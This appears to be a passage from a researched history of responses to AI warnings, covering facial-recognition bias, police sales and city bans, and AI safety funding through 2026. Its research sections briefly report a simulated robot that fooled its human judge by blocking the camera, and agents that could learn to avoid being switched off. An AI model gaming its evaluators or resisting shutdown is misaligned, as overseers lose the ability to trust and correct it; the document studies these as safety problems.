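In February 2018 Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft, published *Gender Shades*, which tested three commercial programs that guess from a photograph whether a person is male or female. Existing collections of test photographs contained mostly men with light skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries.

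Microsoft's program was right 93.7% of the time overall, but it made no mistakes with lighter-skinned men and got about one in five darker-skinned women wrong. The other two programs, IBM's and Face++ from the Chinese company Megvii, had even larger gaps between these two groups.

Buolamwini repeated the test with Deborah Raji in August 2018 and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos. The table shows how often each program guessed wrongly.

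| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | Not tested | 22.5% |
| Amazon | Not tested | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three companies that the first study had named improved a great deal in little more than a year. The two it had not named, Amazon and Kairos, did worse than all three. This is fairly good evidence that publishing the figures caused the improvement, because all five companies sold similar products and could have found the problem themselves. It is not conclusive, because nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, and the named companies may have prepared for this particular test. When IBM tested its own new version, it reported an error rate of about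 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found.

### Selling facial recognition to the police

Amazon disputed the second study. It said that guessing someone's sex is a different task from recognising who they are, which is what police want the software for, and that the researchers had used an old version of Rekognition. The first objection was fair, because a program could be bad at one task and good at the other.

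In December 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement laboratory, published tests of 189 face-matching programs from 99 developers. Amazon had not submitted its program, Rekognition. At the same setting, many of the programs falsely matched two different people 10 to 100 times as often when the faces were African American or Asian as when they were white. Some programs had almost no gap, and several from Asian developers had none for Asian faces.

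The large companies took different positions on selling facial recognition to the police. In July 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to regulate facial recognition, and the company later disclosed that it had refused to sell the technology to a Californian police force because of the risk to women and minorities. Google said in December 2018 that it would not offer a general facial recognition service until it had worked through the policy questions. Amazon kept selling Rekognition to police forces, and in 2019 dozens of AI researchers, including Bengio, asked it to stop.

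IBM, Amazon and Microsoft then all stopped or limited their sales of facial recognition within one week. IBM announced on 8 June 2020 that it was leaving the facial recognition business. Amazon barred police from using Rekognition for a year on 10 June, and Microsoft said the next day that it would not sell the technology to American police until there was a national law regulating it. They acted then because of the murder of George Floyd by a Minneapolis police officer on 25 May and the protests that followed, although facial recognition played no part in Floyd's death. Detroit police had wrongly arrested Robert Williams, the first known victim of a false match, that January, but his case became public only on 24 June, two weeks after the companies had acted.

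Amazon extended its ban indefinitely in 2021, and Congress has not passed the law that Microsoft was waiting for. But police forces had other suppliers, such as NEC and Clearview AI, so the three companies' withdrawal did little to limit police access to the technology.

### City bans

On 14 May 2019, 15 months after *Gender Shades*, San Francisco's supervisors voted 8 to 1 to ban city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. San Francisco was the first large American city to do this, and more than a dozen others followed, including Boston and Portland, Oregon. Councils passed these bans as binding laws in the home region of the companies concerned and in other cities with large technology industries.

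The San Francisco police had ended their trials of the technology in 2017, however, so the ban changed almost nothing for them at first. It became less effective once detectives wanted to use the technology. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that San Francisco officers had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Virginia and New Orleans had relaxed their bans in 2022. Local laws also do not bind federal agents, and in 2025 immigration officers began to identify people in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify.

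Europe has gone further, limiting live police use of facial recognition in the EU's AI Act. In the United States, the software had become more accurate and more common by 2026. Greater accuracy answers the complaint about error rates, but it makes things worse for people who object to surveillance, because an accurate system is better at tracking them.

### Harm, numbers and forecasts

| Warning | First joint or corporate action | First government action | First binding rule |
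|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons letter, July 2015 | Founders' letter, after 25 months | Agreement to hold formal talks, after 17 months | None after 11 years |
| *Gender Shades*, February 2018 | IBM's new version, the same month | San Francisco's ban, after 15 months | The same ban |
| Uber crash, March 2018 | Uber stops testing, the next day | Arizona suspends Uber, after 8 days | Federal crash reports, after 3 years and 3 months |

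Judging by these dates, companies and governments acted fastest after a death, more slowly after published error rates, and slowest after a forecast. Belfield suggested in 2020 that this was partly because experts persuade people more easily when they have respected statistics. AI researchers had statistics on bias and mistakes, but none on the harm that autonomous weapons do to civilians. They could not get any until somebody used the weapons, which they wanted to prevent.

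Another explanation, that responses came faster when fewer people had to agree, fits the dates at least as well. Uber could stop its tests without asking anyone, and Ducey could suspend them with a letter. A ban in San Francisco needed six votes out of 11. A treaty under the weapons convention needs the agreement of all 128 members, including the countries that would have to give up the most. The KAIST case counts against the idea that only harm brings quick action. The warning was only a prediction about what a new laboratory might build, with no victim and no error rate, but the university answered within hours because its president could make the decision alone.

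In December 2024 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3. The resolution was easy to support because it only called for more talks. Still, most governments evidently took the forecast seriously without having to see a massacre first. A few governments that were developing the weapons remained unpersuaded, and the consensus rule let them block an agreement.

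Visible harm also led to only narrow action. Ducey stopped the company whose car had killed someone and left its competitors alone. Microsoft and IBM corrected the errors that the researchers had measured, which was easier than deciding who should be allowed to buy the product. Miller's email described a pattern of small accidents, but it changed nothing in the five days before the crash. Even precise error rates seem to lead to action only when they are publicized.

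Companies acted before governments on cars and facial recognition, usually because their reputation was at risk and they could change a product quickly. They could reverse those changes just as easily, as Google did with its weapons pledge. Government rules took longer, and some of them were also weakened, but a rule let officials punish Cruise when its account of an accident left out the most important part, whereas nobody could have fined a signatory of the 2018 pledge for breaking it. This contrast between companies and governments doesn't hold for weapons, because governments are the customers. They may fear that giving up a weapon would lose them a war, while a company that refuses to build one loses a sale.

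Three cases are too few to show how much faster companies and governments respond to a death than to a forecast. All three are also famous and drew at least some response, so they leave out dangers that everyone ignored. They do show that governments sometimes act without waiting for a victim, since San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition before anyone knew of a wrongful arrest, and that companies sometimes ask for regulation voluntarily, as Microsoft did for the same technology.

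Between 2014 and 2019, the danger of losing control of AI had none of the features that brought quick action in these cases. It had no victims and no agreed measurements, and a serious remedy would have needed the consent of rival companies and states. The lack of agreed measurements has begun to change. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 in response to the results of alignment tests, and no comparable tests existed when Bostrom wrote his book.

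## Spending on AI safety

The signatories of the January 2015 open letter asked for more research, so spending on it is a fairly direct test of the response. The best estimate for these years is in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), which Sebastian Farquhar published through the Centre for Effective Altruism, an Oxford charity. The Future of Life Institute funded the project, and its own grants appear in the figures.

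### What Farquhar counted

Farquhar included organisations that were explicitly trying to reduce existential risk from superintelligence. If an organisation spent only part of its time on this, he estimated the share from its list of projects. He left out computer scientists who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons, and everyone working on near-term policy. He tried to count money in the year people did the work, which was often later than the year a donor announced the gift.

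| Millions of dollars | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical research in companies | 0 | 0.7 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| Technical research in universities | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Technical research in non-profits | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| Strategy and policy | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Ethics, outreach and other | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Total | 1.8 | 3.3 | 6.6 | 9.1 |

In 2014 almost all AI safety work took place at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, but they spent an average of only about $130,000 each. MIRI still had the largest technical group, with seven research fellows.

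Companies did not publish what they spent on safety, so Farquhar asked researchers roughly how much time particular people gave to it. He then assumed that each full-time researcher cost a company $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. The $1.6 million for 2016 represents about five people. He thought DeepMind had three or four at the end of that year, most of them new, and that OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had perhaps one each.

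The figure of $300,000 per person was probably too low, since Haydn Belfield reported that specialists with little experience could earn that much or more in pay alone. At $600,000 each, the companies would have spent $3.2 million in 2016 and the whole field $8.2 million. The number of people would be the same, though, and that number is more striking than the spending. Four safety researchers at $300,000 each would cost about a quarter of 1% of the half a billion dollars a year that Andrej Karpathy guessed DeepMind was spending by early 2018.

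Spending is also a slightly inflated measure of the field's growth. Several researchers moved from charities to DeepMind and OpenAI, and Farquhar reckoned that such a move could raise a person's cost about tenfold without a matching increase in useful work. The 2017 figure is the least reliable, because he made it in February of that year and called it a very loose guess. He also gave a forecast of $10.5 million, which was higher partly because it included $1 million for a charity that taught reasoning skills.

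### Start-ups and public research

AI start-ups raised about $5 billion in 2016, according to AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research*, which uses figures from the data company CB Insights. That was roughly 760 times the $6.56 million the world spent on AI safety.

This comparison is partly unfair, because many of these start-ups only applied existing AI to advertising, finance or health care, and nobody feared losing control of their products. They also did not spend all the money in the year they raised it. But the $5 billion excludes the large companies, which did much of the most advanced research. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that technology giants spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016, 3,000 to 4,600 times the safety total.

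Spending on AI safety looks much larger when compared with public research funding. The US National Science Foundation, which funds university research, expected to spend $194.9 million in 2016 on Information and Intelligent Systems, its main programme for AI. The safety total was about 3.4% of that, but the programme also covered databases and how people use computers. If only a third of the money went to AI itself, as AI Impacts assumes for an earlier year, the share rises to about 10%.

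Both percentages make safety's share of AI spending look larger than it was, however, because they compare the whole world's safety spending with one programme of one American agency. The safety total was about half a percent of the $1.2 billion that the US government expected to spend on unclassified AI research that year. The 5% that Richard Mallah had asked the White House for would have been about nine times Farquhar's count of worldwide safety spending.

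Mallah asked for money for safety "and related work", but Farquhar left out most of the related work. Proving that an aircraft's software cannot crash, or studying why image recognition fails in fog, may later help people control an advanced system. Nobody has a good estimate of how much such work cost. The missing figure matters a good deal for judging the response to the open letter, which was about safety in a broad sense. It matters less for judging the response to Bostrom's warning, which was about systems that might try to stop people from switching them off.

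Spending on AI safety started from almost nothing and roughly doubled in 2015 and again in 2016. Investment in start-ups grew more slowly in 2016, by about 60%.

### Who paid

Much of the early growth in AI safety spending came from Elon Musk's $10 million gift to the Future of Life Institute. Nearly 300 teams applied for a share, and in mid-2015 the institute chose 37 to receive about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI strategy at Oxford and Cambridge. The programme covered present harms and autonomous weapons as well as loss of control, with grants for studies of how AI systems could explain their decisions, human control over weapons, and the economic effects of AI. Farquhar assumed that the teams spent 37% of the grant money in 2016. If so, the programme accounted for more than a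 third of the field's spending that year.

The other main donor was Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It added $1.2 million to Musk's grants in 2015. It worried that more attention to AI safety could lead to "counterproductive regulation", but on balance it expected the grants to make this less likely.

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI $30 million over three years. One year's instalment was larger than Farquhar's forecast for the whole field, but most of it cannot count as safety spending. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) acknowledges that most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI in general. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed a broader partnership. The foundation's director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw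 safety and governance there with another board member.

The foundation was mainly buying influence. It argued that if AI transformed the world within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably be one of the organisations that mattered most, and that an insider could do more than any research grant. Its forecast of OpenAI's importance was excellent, but its claim about insiders is doubtful, given the later disagreements about safety that helped to create Anthropic. Karnofsky also had close personal ties to the people he was funding, which the foundation disclosed. He shared a house with two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister.

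Open Philanthropy's grants to organisations devoted to safety were much smaller. *Future of Humanity Institute — General Support* (2017) lists a grant of just under $2 million to Bostrom's institute. In October 2017 MIRI received $3.75 million over three years, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

Governments funded very little research on loss of control in these years, even though American officials called for it in an October 2016 plan. Karnofsky noted that year that some government funders were interested but seemed to "operate under heavy constraints".

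### What the money bought

For so few people, the researchers produced a lot. Six of them wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), with its cleaning robot, and the White House was quoting it within four months. Two of the six, Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, had received grants from Musk's gift, although Steinhardt's was for a summer school. They turned a philosophical worry into five problems that an ordinary machine learning researcher could work on:

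- how to stop a system from causing damage on the way to its goal
- how to stop it from earning its reward by cheating
- how to supervise it when checking every action would cost too much
- how to let it experiment without doing anything disastrous
- how to make it behave sensibly in situations unlike its training

In the same month, Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute published *Safely Interruptible Agents*. If a robot loses reward when people switch it off, it may learn to avoid them. Orseau and Armstrong showed that some learning methods do not have this problem and that others need only a small change to fix it. This was progress on a problem that Bostrom had described, but only for fairly simple learners. A system that understands what the switch does could still work out that avoiding those people would protect its reward.

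The most influential result came in June 2017, when Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train a system to do something that people can recognise but can't easily define. The method has four steps:

1. The system tries things out and records short video clips of its own behaviour.
2. A person watches two clips at a time and picks the better one.
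3. A second network learns to predict the person's choices by giving each clip a score.
4. The system trains to earn high scores, and the person compares some of its new clips.

If two clips have scores of a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the chance is 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the person's choices as closely as possible.

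A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make. Another was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera so that it appeared to be grasping it. The robot had learned to get approval from the person judging it without doing the task, and this weakness becomes more serious when the person cannot follow what a system is doing.

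OpenAI later used this method to make ChatGPT follow instructions. The method is hard to classify because it made language models more obedient but also turned them into a product that hundreds of millions of people wanted, which intensified the race between laboratories. A grant for safety research can therefore fund work that has both effects.

### Government programmes for AI

Governments spent much more on AI in general. In September 2018 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funds research for the US military, announced that it would spend more than $2 billion on AI over about five years. At $400 million a year, that is more than 40 times Farquhar's forecast for 2017. The agency wanted some of the money to make AI systems more reliable, harder to fool and better at explaining their decisions, so part of the programme was safety research in the broad sense. The programme's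 purpose was to make AI useful to soldiers, who will not rely on a machine that fails unpredictably.

In March 2016, within days of AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol in Seoul, South Korea promised to spend 1 trillion won (about $840 million) on AI by 2020. Two other well-known figures date from that year. China's $15 billion was the size of the AI market it hoped to have by 2018, and Japan's ¥26 trillion was for all of science and technology, so neither shows how much the government planned to spend on AI.

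### Could the field have used more money?

One defence of these small sums is that nobody could have spent much more money well. Hardly anyone was qualified to work on AI safety, and donations alone could not create experts. People in the field said similar things at the time. In August 2017 the careers charity 80,000 Hours surveyed the leaders of 17 organisations, including MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, for *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017). On a scale from 0 to 4, they rated the shortage of good people at 2.5 and the shortage of money at 1.2.

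That is only moderate evidence about AI safety, because the 17 also included groups working on animal welfare and global health. In 2019, 80,000 Hours itself warned that talk of a general talent shortage had confused people, and that it was better to ask which skills were missing.

In 2015 Open Philanthropy reviewed the applications for Elon Musk's grants and concluded that there were more good proposals than the money would cover, so it added its own. It had reservations, because there were fewer very strong proposals than it had expected and few of the funded projects dealt with deep learning. But it suspected that the small size of the grants was partly responsible. The organisers had told finalists that requests for under $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong teams from leading institutions had withdrawn.

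In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Karnofsky was not sure he would find very large grants to make that year, yet he thought the amount of work was "well short of what it productively could be". These views are consistent if earlier neglect caused the shortage of experts. A doctorate takes about five years, so funding students in 2010 would have produced researchers in 2015. Karnofsky therefore thought donors should support a young field steadily for many years.

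The defence is weakest for the companies. A charity had to compete with Google for people who understood deep learning, but DeepMind already employed hundreds of staff and could have asked 20 of them to work on safety instead of three or four. Some would not have been interested or suited to it, and the problems were vague before *Concrete Problems* appeared, though vagueness was a much weaker excuse by 2017.

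### Spending in 2025 and 2026

Toby Ord guessed in his 2020 book *The Precipice* that the world was spending between $10 million and $50 million a year on reducing existential risk from AI. Open Philanthropy, which changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). That is about 150 times what the whole field spent in 2016, and a single $160 million grant to a new research organisation called Resolution is about 24 times that amount. The foundation says that staff time is now its main constraint, so a shortage of people still limits the field.

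Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors, whose grants total about $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. The nearest figures for AI spending as a whole are the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which Tom's Hardware put at about $410 billion for 2025. The companies' plans for 2026, which Fortune reported in October 2026, total as much as $740 billion.

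| | 2016 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $6.6 million | $566 million | $1.85 billion |
| Large technology companies | $20–30 billion on AI | $410 billion of capital spending | $740 billion of capital spending |
| Ratio | 3,000–4,600 to 1 | About 720 to 1 | About 400 to 1 |

The ratio has improved a lot since 2016, though the table gives only a rough idea of how much. Amazon's capital spending includes warehouses. Manifund's list counts some money twice, because donors give to one another. The recent safety figures are mostly money promised over several years, whereas Farquhar tried to count only money already spent. However, the list leaves out what governments and the laboratories spend on safety. Although the ratio has fallen, the gap in dollars has grown roughly thirtyfold.

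Governments now pay for some AI safety work directly. Britain announced £100 million in April 2023 for the team that became its AI Safety Institute. American agencies have spent far more on using AI. Their commitments to AI contracts rose from $261 million in 2022 to $7.2 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026*.

The largest gap in the figures is the laboratories' own spending. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to four years of research on controlling superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received close to that share. Zhang Hongjiang, the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, told 程 (2026) in *专访张宏江*, an interview for the Chinese news service Yicai, that spending on safety research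 was still far too low. He compared it with nuclear power, where safety gets a much larger share of research. More money may not be enough. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reports that people in the industry think the race for AI may be incompatible with safety.

Much of the new money depends on the success of the companies whose products worry the researchers. The OpenAI Foundation, which expects to give $250 million in 2026, holds a large stake in OpenAI. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor, also have much of their wealth tied up in AI. If the value of the AI companies collapsed, safety funding would probably shrink too, although one person Chen consulted thought the money might then matter much less.
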